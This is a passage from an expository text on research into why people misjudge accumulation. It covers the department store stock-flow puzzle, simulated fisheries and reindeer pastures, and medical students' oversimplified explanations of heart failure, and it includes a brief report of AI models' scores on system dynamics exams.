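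All 37 then answered the usual four questions about a five-minute graph. None of the 18 who had failed the warm-up could say when the store was fullest, while 53 percent of those who had passed it could. So some people seem not to grasp accumulation at all, while others can add up a stock when told to but don't think to do it when the question changes.

### The correlation heuristic

Cronin and colleagues attribute the common wrong answers to a correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock behaves like its flows. Someone who reasons this way expects the store to be fullest when people are entering fastest.

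In a direct test, 282 MIT students drew the number of people in the store over time. Each student saw one of eight pairs of lines showing the rates at which people entered and left. Only 54 percent drew a curve with the right general shape, and 71 percent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the line for entries or of entries minus exits. In one version, people leave at a steady rate, while the rate of people entering starts at the same level and rises in a straight line. The store should fill faster and faster, but 89 percent of those who got it wrong drew a straight line. Some other drawings showed the store filling up while more people were leaving than entering.

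The heuristic gives the right answer when the net inflow grows exponentially. If the net inflow is *e^(gt)*, the stock is *e^(gt)/g* plus a constant, so both curves have the same shape. Suppose 100 people are in the store and the net inflow is 100 in the first minute, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. The number inside rises to 200, 400 and 800, doubling each minute as the net inflow does. But if the net inflow then falls to 200 and 100, the number inside still rises, to 1,000 and 1,100.

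Someone who has mostly seen growth can therefore use the heuristic for years without noticing the mistake. For example, the American federal deficit and national debt correlated at 0.80 between 1950 and 2005. But a smaller deficit still adds to the debt, which falls only if the government runs a surplus.

However, the heuristic does not explain every failure. The greatest net inflow is easy to spot on a line graph but hard to find in a table or list. People given a table or list rarely chose it, but they made about as many mistakes as people given a graph. In around half of their wrong answers, they said that the fullest minute could not be determined. People may use the heuristic because they do not know how to solve the puzzle and a large gap between two lines stands out.

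### When people do better

Psychologists in Heidelberg argued that the tasks made people seem less capable than they are. In *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*, Fischer (2015) describes an experiment in which 107 people aged 23 to 75 answered multiple-choice questions without graphs. In one, they had to choose how to keep the water level constant in a bathtub that had been filling for ten minutes despite a leaky drain. Ninety-eight percent chose the correct answer, which was to close the tap a little, and 90 percent solved a similar problem about a piggy bank.

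These two questions are much easier than the department store task, partly because they are in words. They also had only three possible answers, most people have run a bath, and the correct answer about the piggy bank nearly stated the rule. A third question is better evidence. Participants read that carbon dioxide emissions are twice as high as absorption and chose what would happen to the amount in the atmosphere if emissions fell by 30 percent. The amount would keep rising, because emissions would still be 1.4 times absorption. Someone using the correlation heuristic would answer that it would fall, but 70 percent chose correctly.

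*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* (Fischer and Degen, 2012) also reports that about 80 percent of people solved purely verbal problems. Its 277 participants seem to include the same 107, so this is probably not a separate confirmation.

The Heidelberg experiments also showed that people sometimes know an answer they cannot draw. When asked in words about the flows needed to make a stock fall or stay level, 89 percent answered correctly, but only 57 percent could draw the same answer. When the inflow had to equal the outflow, 22 percent drew two parallel lines some distance apart, apparently to mean "equal". This may explain some mistakes in tasks where people draw flows, but it cannot explain mistakes in the department store task, where they only name a minute.

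The usual version of the puzzle does not say how many people are in the store at the start, so anyone who plans to keep a running total may think it cannot be solved. When the researchers added this number to a written version, the share of correct answers rose from 40 to 80 percent. The starting number does not affect when the store is fullest, so the improvement suggests that many people were trying to calculate and had not seen the shortcut.

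With Gonzalez, Fischer also tested whether people do better when they look at the graph as a whole. In a group of 43, only 19 percent could name the minute when the store was fullest, but 65 percent correctly said that the number inside was increasing between minutes 1 and 14, and 84 percent that it was decreasing afterward. People did better on the new questions partly because these gave away where the lines cross, which is the hardest thing to recognize as important. The new questions also offered only three answers, and people had just said whether more were entering or leaving in each period.

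In a subtler test, people described either the overall shape of American states on a map or the location of their capitals before they saw the puzzle. Among those who answered the original questions immediately afterward, people who had described shapes averaged 27 percent correct on the two stock questions, compared with 12 percent for those who had described the location of capitals. Neither group differed significantly from a control group, so this is weak evidence that a general habit of attention matters. In a later study of 353 students, *How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?*, questions about the whole graph helped, but the benefit disappeared when the questions turned to details.

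Among the changes that kept the same type of graph, describing the problem in terms of money helped most. *Managing our Debt* (Newell, Kary and colleagues, 2013) tested this with students. Some completed a line showing carbon dioxide emissions so that the amount in the atmosphere would level off, and others completed a line showing a person's spending so that a debt would level off. In both cases, the inflow had to fall until it equaled the outflow. Two of 25 students managed this with carbon dioxide, compared with 13 of 25 with debt. In a third group, whose instructions suggested thinking of emissions as spending, seven of 25 succeeded with carbon dioxide.

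Newell and colleagues tested the three groups one after another over four months instead of assigning students at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap in results. The gap is large, though, and their explanation is plausible. People already know that spending more than they earn puts them further into debt, and they are used to watching a debt over weeks or months. A bath is equally familiar, but someone running one usually just turns off the tap before it overflows.

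### Reasoning or graph reading?

Most people can name the highest point of each line, but as Fischer and her Heidelberg colleagues point out, that takes little skill with graphs. A better test is whether people can see the features they need to solve the puzzle. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) showed 957 people 18 versions of the graph and asked which of the two areas between the lines was larger. They were right about 98 percent of the time. Yet when they were then given the puzzle with one of these graphs, only 18 percent knew when the store was fullest and 13 percent when it was emptiest. Making the difference between the areas more obvious did not help.

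People therefore fail mainly because of faulty reasoning. They can see the crossing point and compare the areas, but they do not realize what these mean for the number of people inside. The debt experiment also supports this, since the graphs were equally hard to read in both settings. Poor graph reading and drawing can still make the results worse, especially in tasks that require a sketch.

Many adults can apply the rule for accumulation when a question mentions both flows and asks only whether the stock will rise or fall, so it would go too far to conclude that most adults do not understand accumulation. They have more trouble when they must think of the rule themselves and work out its consequences as the flows change. A question about a bath or a bank account may remind them of the rule, while a graph of people entering and leaving a store may lead them to look for a peak.

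### Do better puzzle solvers manage stocks better?

Researchers had largely assumed, without testing it, that understanding accumulation helps someone run a warehouse. The 79 German business students in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* first played an inventory game, deciding each week for 26 weeks how many pump parts to start producing. Production took three weeks, and late deliveries drove customers away. Strohhecker also gave the students five written tasks after the game, including the bathtub task and a version of the department store task set in a bank branch. They scored 49 percent on average on these tasks.

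Of the 72 students with usable results, 33 had higher costs in the game than they would have had by simply starting as many parts as customers had just ordered. Students who scored higher on the written tasks tended to have lower costs. The correlation was −0.31, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in costs. Once Strohhecker took intelligence and knowledge of economics into account, the link was much weaker and no longer statistically significant.

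That does not rule out a real effect. Students who scored well on the written tasks also tended to be more intelligent and know more economics, and the effects of these factors are hard to separate in a sample of this size. The game also involved a production delay and customers who reacted to poor service, neither of which the puzzles test. A follow-up, *Intelligence and (Mis)Understanding of Accumulation as Explaining Factors of Stock Management Failures*, found that understanding did influence performance, though slightly less than intelligence. But its statistical model explained only about 17 percent of the variation in performance, and the paper concluded that earlier work had overstated the importance of stock-flow failure. Solving the puzzle is thus a poor guide to how well someone will manage a stock, whether of goods or of a natural resource such as fish.

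### AI models in the examination room

AI models have also had to work out stocks from graphs of their flows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas (2026) gave three models the midterm and final exams that 28 students had taken at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. The course instructor graded the answers.

| | Midterm | Final | Drawing stocks and flows (midterm) |
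|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 78 | 72 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 | 76 | 76 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 60 | 67 | 13 |
| Student average | 67 | 59 | 91 |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat the student average on both examinations, but all three models fell behind on the midterm question that asked them to draw a stock from its flows and a net flow from its stock. They tended to describe the curve in words and lost marks for this, although most of the descriptions were sensible. Like the people who knew that two flows had to be equal but drew them apart, the models may have understood more than their drawings showed. Çetiner and colleagues regard the scores as a lower limit because the models received only the examination paper and a one-line instruction to answer it. The version of ChatGPT tested, 5.2, is also older than the GPT-6.2 Sol that played the beer game with a typhoon warning.

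## Managing simulated fish stocks and reindeer pastures

In the department store task, the number of people inside has no effect on how many come in. A fish stock is different, because the fish left in the sea produce next year's fish. A very small stock produces few young, and a very large one runs out of food and space and stops growing. The size of the catch therefore also affects how fast the stock grows back.

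Economists usually explain overfishing as a commons problem. Suppose that ten firms share a bay, and that adding a boat would earn one of them $100,000 but cost the ten firms $150,000 in future catches, split equally. That firm bears only $15,000 of the loss, so it profits from adding the boat even though the group becomes poorer. The standard remedy is to give someone the right to keep others out. *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, which covers 800 species in 170 national fishing zones over more than 50 years, concludes that property rights make a stock less likely to collapse, although the effect varies between countries and species.

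Erling Moxnes, who studies system dynamics at the University of Bergen in Norway, suspected that the commons problem only partly explains why people overuse resources. In his experiments, each participant has sole control of the resource, so competition cannot explain any overuse.

### A fishery with one owner

*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports Moxnes's 1998 experiment, in which 83 people each managed the same simulated, previously unfished fish stock. Most came from Norway's fisheries sector, including boat owners, regulators and researchers. On average, they built 60 percent more fishing capacity than they should have and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level.

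Their decisions fitted a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing. The rule works well at first, when fish are plentiful. But profits are large and still rising when the owner should stop buying, and the owner has only uncertain information about how fast the fish breed. The boats then remain in the fleet for years.

*The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) compares this to filling a glass through a funnel. Someone who turns off the tap when the glass is full will spill water, because the funnel still holds some. In another of Moxnes's experiments, high school students tried to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per liter in a simulator. They overshot it by an average of 86 percent, because they kept drinking while alcohol was still in the stomach.

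Moxnes also simulated a sole owner who follows the rule of growing profits, and produced a boom and collapse much like that of Norway's herring catch in the twentieth century. He adjusted the model to match historical catches, so the simulation shows only that a fishery can collapse in this way without competition. He also points to the many governments that subsidized their fleets after gaining control of waters up to 200 miles from their coasts in the late 1970s. He takes this as a strong sign that they misunderstood the problem, but pressure from fishing communities could also explain the subsidies.

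People do not always take too much, however. In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) had 121 people in Italy and the Netherlands make up to 100 withdrawals from a stock of 1,000 units. They left fish out of the instructions to avoid arousing pity. The stock grew fastest when 500 units remained, so the best plan was to take 500 units first, then 375 each time, and everything left at the end.

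About 45 percent of participants alternated between heavy withdrawals and periods of recovery, and 34 percent tried to keep either the stock or the withdrawals steady. Another 17 percent took very little. They may have assumed that a larger stock always grows faster, although a stock of 1,000 units did not grow at all. Participants earned an average of €11, while perfect decisions would have earned them €15 to €20. They did better when they had a tool for predicting growth and, to a lesser extent, when they knew the exact size of the stock.

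### Why small cuts to a reindeer herd fail

In Moxnes's reindeer task, the resource is lichen, the main winter food of reindeer. Grass dies back in the autumn and regrows from its roots, but lichen grows on top of what the animals have left, so a pasture with little lichen grows slowly. Very thick lichen also grows slowly, because the bottom rots almost as fast as the top grows.

The simplest version has one stock, the thickness of the lichen in millimeters, and one decision, the size of the herd. Schaffernicht, López–Astorga and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Misperception*, give the growth formula, which simplifies to:

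*growth in a year = lichen × (60 − lichen) / 180*

The lichen grows fastest, at 5 mm a year, when it is 30 mm thick. A thousand reindeer eat 4 mm a year, so the pasture can support at most 1,250 animals indefinitely. The participant takes over from an owner who increased the herd from 1,150 to 1,850 over 15 years, while the lichen thinned from 50 mm to 24.4 mm. The goal is to reach the largest sustainable herd as quickly as possible.

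The best first move is to keep no reindeer for a year. The lichen then grows by 4.8 mm, to 29.2 mm. In the second year it grows by almost exactly 5 mm. The pasture needs 0.8 mm of that to reach 30 mm, and the other 4.2 mm will feed 1,056 animals. From the third year on, the owner can keep 1,250.

The table shows what happens if the owner instead removes 100 animals every year.

| Year | Lichen at the start (mm) | Reindeer that the year's growth can feed | Actual herd |
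|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 | 1,206 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 1,166 | 1,650 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 1,068 | 1,450 |
| 6 | 15.7 | 966 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 13.6 | 879 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 827 | 850 |
| 11 | 12.5 | 823 | 750 |

In year 6, the herd is down to 1,250. A healthy pasture could support that many, but this one now grows only enough lichen for 966. Each year between years 2 and 7, the lichen thins and its growth falls by enough to cancel about half of that year's cut in the herd. The lichen does not start to recover until year 11, by which time the owner has removed 1,100 animals.

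Cutting the herd straight to 1,250 does not work either. A herd of that size eats 5 mm of lichen a year, and the lichen grows that much only when it is 30 mm thick. The lichen would thin slowly, to about 20 mm after 15 years. A herd of 1,206 would keep the lichen at its depleted thickness, so the owner must cut the herd below that number for the lichen to recover.

### What participants did

In the original, more complicated reindeer experiment, described in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes had 48 people set reindeer quotas over 12 simulated years for West Finnmark, a real and heavily grazed district of northern Norway. They were supposed to maximize long-term income, but all allowed too many reindeer. Their decisions were worth an average of 342 million Norwegian kroner, or 29 percent of what the best policy would have earned. Half achieved less than 10 percent of that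 maximum, although the best participant came within 7 percent of it.

Half of the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen grows at each level. They earned an average of 509 million kroner, only 43 percent of the maximum, while the others averaged 175 million. A separate explanation of how the lichen system works had no significant effect.

Moxnes later used the one-stock version to rule out other difficulties. Participants could change the herd freely, measurements were perfect and nothing varied at random. They also received the previous owner's figures for every year, from which they could have calculated lichen growth. In the first of those years, for example, the lichen thinned by 1.8 mm while 1,150 reindeer ate 4.6 mm, so it must have grown by 2.8 mm. The 33 students who received no advice set an average herd of 1,701 in their first year. By year 10, their lichen averaged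 only 12 mm.

Sawicka and Kopainsky (2008) report in *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* that the students then improved with each of two more attempts. Performance was much the same when researchers changed the task's setting from a pasture to a computer security team.

Sawicka and Kopainsky also let eight students in Zurich experiment with the pasture before their first real attempt. Four did very well in the first attempt, and all eight had succeeded by the third. However, most had studied natural resource management, and the comparison group came from Moxnes's earlier experiments. Kopainsky and Sawicka (2011) later found, in *Simulator‐supported descriptions of complex dynamic problems*, that such a tool improved both performance and understanding. Tabacaru, Kopainsky and colleagues (2009), in *How Can We Assess Whether Our Simulation Models Improve the System Understanding*,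 had suggested that the tool might simply give people another attempt, in which they may find a good strategy by chance.

The task becomes harder when the herd is a second stock, with animals that breed and starve. Schaffernicht and colleagues simulated three rules that an untrained owner might use. One rule changes the herd in the same direction as the last change in food, and adds a few animals when food is steady. Another aims for 60 mm of food because more food seems better, although no food grows at that level. The third aims for the correct 30 mm. The problems included low production, oscillation and results that depended heavily on the starting conditions. The oscillation came from ignoring a delay, as in the beer game. No people took part, so the simulations show how such reasoning would fail but not how common it is.

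### Two advisers who disagree

Real owners can ask experts for advice, but experts often disagree. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes gave 134 people the one-stock task with two conflicting recommendations. One adviser, whom he calls the populist, said the herd had caused no serious problems and recommended keeping it at 1,800 for a few years. The other recommended the best policy, which was to cut the herd to zero and rebuild it as the lichen recovered.

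About half of the participants had an "activist" as their second adviser, who blamed the previous owner's greed and gave no evidence about this pasture. The rest had a "systems analyst", who explained that the lichen had thinned because the reindeer ate it faster than it grew back.

| Advice | Average herd in the first year | Average lichen in year 10 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 |
| Populist and activist | 1,240 | 25 |
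| Populist and systems analyst | 1,450 | 19 |

People did better with advice, and the activist was more persuasive than the analyst. Yet only 8 percent cut the herd to zero, and Moxnes estimates that the advice had no effect on 56 percent. Participants wiped out the lichen about as often with advice as without it.

Many of the participants influenced by the advice chose a herd of around 900, halfway between the two recommendations. Under the growth formula, a steady herd of 900 would bring the lichen back to almost 30 mm in four years, so compromise happened to work well. Compromise would have worked less well if the second adviser had suggested cutting the herd only to 1,400.

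The benefit of getting advice at all is also less certain than the difference between the activist and the analyst. Moxnes randomly assigned people to one of those two advisers, but the group without advice came from earlier classes of students, while the advised groups included military personnel.

The analyst's explanation seems to have worked only when the audience could follow it. Among students who had spent 9 to 15 hours learning about stocks and flows, the average first-year herd was 1,294, compared with 1,635 among the military personnel. Even those students did no better with the analyst than with the activist. Moxnes suggests that analysts could help activists develop sound policies and leave the communication to them.

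### Growth and famine in Tanaland and Moro

Dörner's students had faced a similar problem in Tanaland, the simulated African region that most of them ruined. In *The Logic of Failure*, he describes how they improved farming and medical care, so people had more to eat and lived longer, and more children survived. But the food supply grew by roughly the same amount each year, while the population grew by a percentage of its size, adding more people each year than the year before.

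This can look like success for a long time. Suppose there are 1,000 people and enough food for 1,100. The population grows by 5 percent a year, and the food supply grows enough to feed another 60 people each year. The surplus increases for the first four years, until it could feed about 125 people. It then shrinks, and in year 13 there is no longer enough food for everyone. By then the population has nearly doubled.

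Attempts to increase the harvest could also have side effects. When participants killed the mice and monkeys that ate the crops, the insects these animals had eaten multiplied, and leopards, having lost their prey, began to attack livestock.

In Moro, the simulation of Sahel herders, fighting the tsetse fly keeps more cattle alive, and new wells provide water for bigger herds and greener pastures. A health service keeps more people alive. But a herd that grows too large eats the grass faster than it grows back, and the wells can draw more groundwater than the rain replaces. The cattle then starve, and more people depend on them than before.

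These simulations show how several sensible improvements can together cause a disaster. But so many things change at once that it is hard to tell which ones the participants misjudged. Moxnes's pasture simulation makes this easier to tell because it has only one stock and one decision.

### Why sole owners still overuse a resource

Moxnes thinks most participants have a static picture of the pasture, in which each herd size corresponds to a certain amount of lichen. On this view, they expect the amount of lichen to stay the same if the herd does, and to recover if the herd gets a little smaller. This mistake resembles the stock-flow failure in the department store task. It would explain why participants became frustrated and sometimes changed quotas in the wrong direction. A participant who has cut the herd and sees even less lichen the next year may well conclude that the cut was a mistake.

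Moxnes (2000) summarizes four experiments in *Not only the tragedy of the commons*, a paper with nearly the same title as the fishery study. He argues that such rules would make sense for a resource without a stock. Grass comes close to this because it regrows every year. A herder who has slightly too many animals one summer can remove a few and expect enough grass for the rest the next year, whereas damage to lichen carries over from one year to the next.

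The curved growth rate adds to the confusion. While the previous owner raised the herd from 1,150 to 1,500, the lichen's yearly loss fell slightly, from 1.8 to 1.5 mm, because thinner lichen grew faster. It looked as if the pasture could easily feed more animals. Once the lichen was thinner than 30 mm, further thinning slowed its growth, and the yearly loss reached 2.5 mm by the end. In the original experiment, participants did much better when they had exact growth figures, which suggests that this curve accounts for some of the poor results. But their quotas still tended to follow recent changes in the lichen, so Moxnes suspects that they used the figures mainly to adjust a number they already had in mind.

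Overuse can occur even without slow feedback, as in the one-stock task, where participants saw the exact thickness of the lichen every year and could change the herd at once. Feedback also corrected mistakes less than one might expect. Among people who started with at least 1,700 animals, those who had received the better advice reduced their herds only slightly faster than those who had received none. Delay probably does contribute to overuse in the fishery, because the boats are already built when profits start to fall.

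Of these explanations, the static picture fits the reindeer results best, because participants kept overusing the pasture even when they had the growth figures or timely reports. However, Moxnes inferred it mostly from participants' decisions, and some may have understood the direction of the change but hesitated to get rid of an entire herd.

### Real pastures are less predictable

A real herder could not easily sell every animal and buy back a thousand the next year, and might not know how fast the lichen grows. In *A Decision-Tool for Adaptation of Reindeer Herds to Rangelands*, a manual for herding districts, Moxnes, Danell and colleagues (2003) admit that no district had good estimates of the growth rate. Their tool estimates it from past herd sizes and lichen measurements, as participants could have done, but it can treat a change in how people measure lichen as a change in the lichen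 itself. They also warn that lichen may not limit the herd if summer pasture is scarce or other winter food is good enough.

A more basic objection is that a fixed herd limit makes no sense in the Arctic. STEPS Centre's *Why killing reindeer is poor science* makes this case in discussing Jovsset Ánte Sara, a Sami herder who lost a Supreme Court challenge to the Norwegian state's order to reduce his herd to 75 animals. The article argues that herd sizes there depend more on the weather than on how many animals share the pasture, and that herders move between pastures. It recommends that herders instead cut their herds quickly in bad conditions and rebuild them quickly when conditions improve. It adds that the right number depends on what herders want, since a few fat animals suit someone selling meat, while a family that uses its animals in several ways may want more.

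This is a strong objection to treating 1,250, or any other number from a simple model, as a permanent limit. It is a weaker objection to Moxnes's account of why people fail at his task, where the best policy is also to cut the herd quickly and then rebuild it. Variable weather changes how much lichen grows, but lichen that reindeer ate last year is still missing this year. Moxnes and colleagues add that herders can't safely find out by trial and error whether other winter food would be enough. Reindeer prefer lichen and will keep eating it while any remains, so herders would learn the answer only when the lichen was nearly gone.

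## How medical students oversimplify the heart

Moxnes suspected that his participants had a static picture of the pasture, but his experiments could not show where such a picture comes from. A study of how medical students learn gives a better idea, although it involved no simulation for them to control. Researchers interviewed the students about the heart and blood vessels, then traced their mistakes to textbooks, laboratory methods and habits of thought.

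In *The nature of conceptual understanding in biomedicine*, Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1988) analyzed the main example, a mistaken explanation of heart failure. The students usually erred by treating the system as simpler than it is, a tendency the researchers call the reductive bias.

### What students said about heart failure

*Knowledge Acquisition for Application* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1992) describes the interviews. The researchers asked medical school teachers which concepts were both important in practice and hard to learn. They then questioned students individually, for about two hours per concept. They first asked what analogies the student used and invited a free discussion, before later questions could hint at answers. They then asked for basic definitions and worked back up to clinical cases.

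In heart failure, the heart no longer pumps enough blood for the body's needs. Its muscle fibers contain two sets of overlapping filaments. Tiny arms on one set grip the other set and pull, which shortens the fiber. In rough terms:

*force = arms that can reach something to grip × share of those arms that are active*

If 100 arms can reach and 40 percent of them are active, 40 arms pull. If chemical changes reduce the active share to 20 percent, the force halves, even though the muscle hasn't stretched. According to the researchers, this second factor, activation, explains heart failure. The sick muscle gets too little energy, and the heart grows larger as a result.

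Most of the students had cause and effect the wrong way round. They said the heart gets too big, which pulls the filaments apart until the arms have too little to grip. Of the 28 students, 18 gave this as all or part of their explanation (seven of the 14 first-years and 11 of the 14 second-years). The difference between the years could be due to chance, but nothing suggests the extra year helped. All 28 students had recently studied the heart and blood vessels, and their main textbook gave the correct explanation without mentioning overstretching. Some heart specialists made the same mistake, and it also appears in a 1982 cardiology textbook.

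### Four half-true beliefs

The students reached this explanation through four beliefs, each of which has some truth in it.

The students started with a single fiber of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs. As researchers stretch such a fiber, the greatest force it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. The students attributed the whole curve to how well the fiber's filaments line up. Alignment does explain why very long fibers are weak, since fewer of the arms on one set of filaments can reach the other set. But a very short fiber is weak because its activation partly shuts down.

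The students also assumed that heart muscle works like skeletal muscle. Both have the same filaments and arms, but a heart fiber tears before it reaches most of the lengths at which a skeletal fiber weakens. Skeletal muscle also contracts at full activation, whereas heart muscle never does, so changes in activation matter much more in the heart.

Next, the students treated the whole heart as one large fiber. A heart that fills with more blood does contract more forcefully, and the graph of this looks like the first part of the curve for a single fiber. But the heart's fibers don't lengthen in proportion to the volume of blood. If the heart's chamber were a sphere, the length of the fibers around it would grow with the cube root of its volume, so doubling the blood would stretch them by only 26 percent.

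Finally, the students wrongly concluded that a large heart fails because its fibers have stretched too far. Failing hearts are large, but the surrounding tissue keeps the fibers from stretching that far. An enlarging heart also adds new contracting units along each fiber, which brings the existing ones back to a more normal length.

These beliefs support one another. If heart fibers weaken when they stretch, an overfilled heart should weaken too, and its weakness then seems to confirm that the fibers do. A student can also start from the enlarged heart, look for a cause and find it in the curve for skeletal muscle. Someone who corrects only one of the beliefs still has three others that make the corrected one seem plausible.

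Laboratory methods and teaching also helped obscure the role of activation. Scientists worked out the original curve with muscle from frogs' legs, which was large and easy to mount, and kept activation at its maximum. For the heart, they chose the small muscles that control the valves, because these are straight enough to have a measurable length, and raised their activation with drugs. Textbooks then plotted force against length on two-dimensional graphs, with activation fixed. Each choice made sense, but a student who saw only the graphs could easily conclude that only length mattered.

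A popular analogy had the same effect. It compares the arms in a muscle to a rowing crew, which gives a good idea of how they pull. But it also suggests that the arms all pull at once, and that a short fiber is weak because its arms get tangled, as oars would.

Students often described activation correctly when the researchers asked about it directly, but left it out when they had to explain heart failure. Similarly, some people in the department store experiments could add up a stock when told to, but did not think to do so when the question changed.

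### Six ways to simplify a system

The heart-failure explanation combines several kinds of simplification. *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding* (Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, 1991) gives a longer list, with examples from other interviews. The table shows six kinds from that list.

| What the system is like | How students treated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing | Static | Taking a faster flow of blood to mean a larger volume of blood |
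| Continuous | A series of steps | Dividing the circulation into stages, and so misjudging how the heart's output affects what flows back into it |
| Interacting | Independent | Learning how vessels stretch and how blood flows from separate chapters, and never combining the two |
| Varied in its causes | Always the same | Explaining almost all high blood pressure by the resistance of the vessels |
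| More than its parts | The sum of its parts | Expecting the heart to behave like one of its fibers |
| Similar to something else | Identical to it | Confusing how heavy blood is for its volume with how thick and sticky it is |

The mistake in the first row resembles the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a stock to behave like its flows. Students who made it thought a heart pumping faster would send more blood into the veins and raise the pressure there. The pressure actually falls, because the heart also draws blood out of the veins faster.

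Simplifying can lead to bad medical advice. One student discussed a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhea. Vomiting removes acid from the body and diarrhea removes bicarbonate, a base, so the student assumed the two losses would balance each other and concluded that "it's better to do both of them at the same time". But the body regulates acid and base together with its fluids, and a patient who loses fluid both ways may become dangerously dehydrated.

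### Knowledge shields

People may keep a simple model even after seeing evidence against it. Feltovich and his colleagues later called the arguments people use to set such evidence aside "knowledge shields."

Many medical students compared blood vessels to household plumbing, where water flows under steady pressure through rigid pipes and the main obstacle is resistance. But the heart pumps in pulses through elastic vessels. With each beat, it has to speed up the blood and stretch the vessel walls, and the blood's inertia and the walls' stiffness both oppose the flow. The students' courses usually covered this, and the students knew that blood vessels stretch. But some made this fact fit the plumbing model by reasoning that stretching could affect the flow only by making a vessel wider or narrower, which changes its resistance.

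People can also protect a model by limiting where the evidence against it applies. A student who learns that heart fibers cannot stretch far enough to lose their grip might reply that this is true only of healthy hearts. The reply sounds reasonable, and some principles do have exceptions, so a listener who doesn't know the right answer may not be able to tell whether the objection is sound or just protects the model. Such replies are more suspicious when someone finds a new exception for every piece of contrary evidence and can't say what would change their mind.

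Dörner thought the mayors of Lohhausen stopped revising their beliefs because they felt helpless. The medical students faced no emergency like the mayors' did, which suggests that people can also keep a wrong belief because their other beliefs make it look right.

### Several analogies and repeated cases

As a remedy for oversimplification, Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988) propose in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* that people learn a difficult idea in several ways and return to the same cases from different angles, so that they can later combine the knowledge a new case requires. They intend the theory for advanced learners in subjects where cases with the same name differ too much for one rule to cover them. For example, two patients may have high blood pressure for quite different reasons.

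For muscle, the researchers add analogies that make up for what the rowing crew leaves out:

- Two crews facing each other in one boat show that the fiber pulls toward its middle.
- A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows that the fiber can shorten although the filaments stay the same length. It also shows that the shortening has a limit.
- A woven finger trap, which tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out, shows that there is a limit to stretching.
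- A galley in which someone calls out which rowers should pull shows that activation can vary.

The learner keeps all of these pictures but uses only the parts that fit the question. The finger trap, for example, helps the learner think about a long fiber but does not show what produces the force.

The researchers wrote computer programs to help people return to cases. The programs divide each case into short scenes and let the learner move between them by theme. One used scenes from the film *Citizen Kane*, and others covered heart medicine and military strategy. A short scene gives a beginner less to take in but keeps the connections that a simplified textbook example would remove.

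Spiro and colleagues report two experiments on revisiting cases. In the first, high school students read about events and ideas of the twentieth century three times. One group read them under the same three headings each time. The other read them in new pairs each time, with comments on how they were related. On a memory test, the group with fixed headings improved by 83 percent and the group with changing pairs by 42 percent. But when students had to remember the gist of quotations they had not studied, the group with changing pairs improved by 129 percent and the group with fixed headings by only 28 percent.

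These figures look more impressive than they are because a percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score. Similar experiments showed the same pattern, but the differences were often small. Remembering the gist of a new quotation is also very different from diagnosing a patient.

The second experiment was closer to real use. Thirty-four people studied the social effects of technology by reading cases such as a French attempt to develop an electric car. Afterward, one group reread parts of the cases grouped by different combinations of themes, while the other practiced answering factual questions. The practice group knew more facts, scoring 52.6 compared with 47.4. On essays about new problems, the two groups did not differ significantly after the second session, but after the fourth, the rereading group scored 9.5 and the practice group 7.2.

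This is reasonable evidence that factual drill prepares people poorly for new problems, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the comparison group did not do another kind of thoughtful study, such as discussing the cases or writing practice essays. Neither experiment tested whether several analogies would correct the mistake about heart failure.

### Designers simplify too

*Keeping it too simple* (Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues, 2004) applied the idea to people who design technology for difficult work. The features that make a task hard for people also show where intelligent technology could help. But designing that technology is also complex, so its designers face the same difficulties as the people they want to help.

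Suppose a designer thinks of a chemical process as a series of steps and builds a display that shows one step at a time. Operators who also think in steps will find it easy to use. But if cooling one tank changes the pressure in the next, neither the display nor their own understanding of the process will help them notice. The display reinforces the operators' simplified view, much as textbook graphs reinforced the students' beliefs about the heart.

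Hoffman and Woods (2005), in *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems*, call the tendency to oversimplify "a necessary consequence of learning", because nobody learns everything about a system at once. On this view, designers should expect operators to have an incomplete picture of a system, whether it is a chemical plant or an AI system, and help them discover where that picture is wrong. Engineers may not simplify as often as medical students do, because they can test a design and see it fail, while a student may never have to use an explanation of heart failure.

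### When a simple model is good enough

The figures on heart failure come from only 28 students, and the people who interviewed them also developed the theory. Some students may also have learned the mistake from their teachers. The researchers, who taught at medical schools, had often seen teachers explain heart failure by overstretching. This wouldn't explain why the teachers and a textbook got it wrong, but it weakens the case that students arrived at the error through their own habits of thought.

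The reductive bias is also a very broad idea. Treating two things as too similar counts as simplification, and so does keeping them too separate. Almost any mistake about a complex system leaves something out, so researchers can usually attribute it to the bias afterward. A stronger test would be to use how a course presents the subject to predict which mistakes its students will make. For example, researchers could teach one group about muscle with activation fixed and another with activation varying from the start, then ask both to explain heart failure.

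The interviews are more convincing as a warning that schools testing only recall could miss these misunderstandings entirely. In a study of students who had just finished their course on the heart and blood vessels, those who did better on memory tests did not do better on tests of deeper understanding or clinical use.

Spiro and colleagues recommend simplifying for orderly subjects, for beginners who will go no further and for details that make little difference. But they worry that people keep the first model after they need a better one, and that a warning about its limits often does not prevent this. They suggest pointing out at every step where a simple model misleads and how it connects to other models.

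## Learning from remembered cases in a simulated water plant

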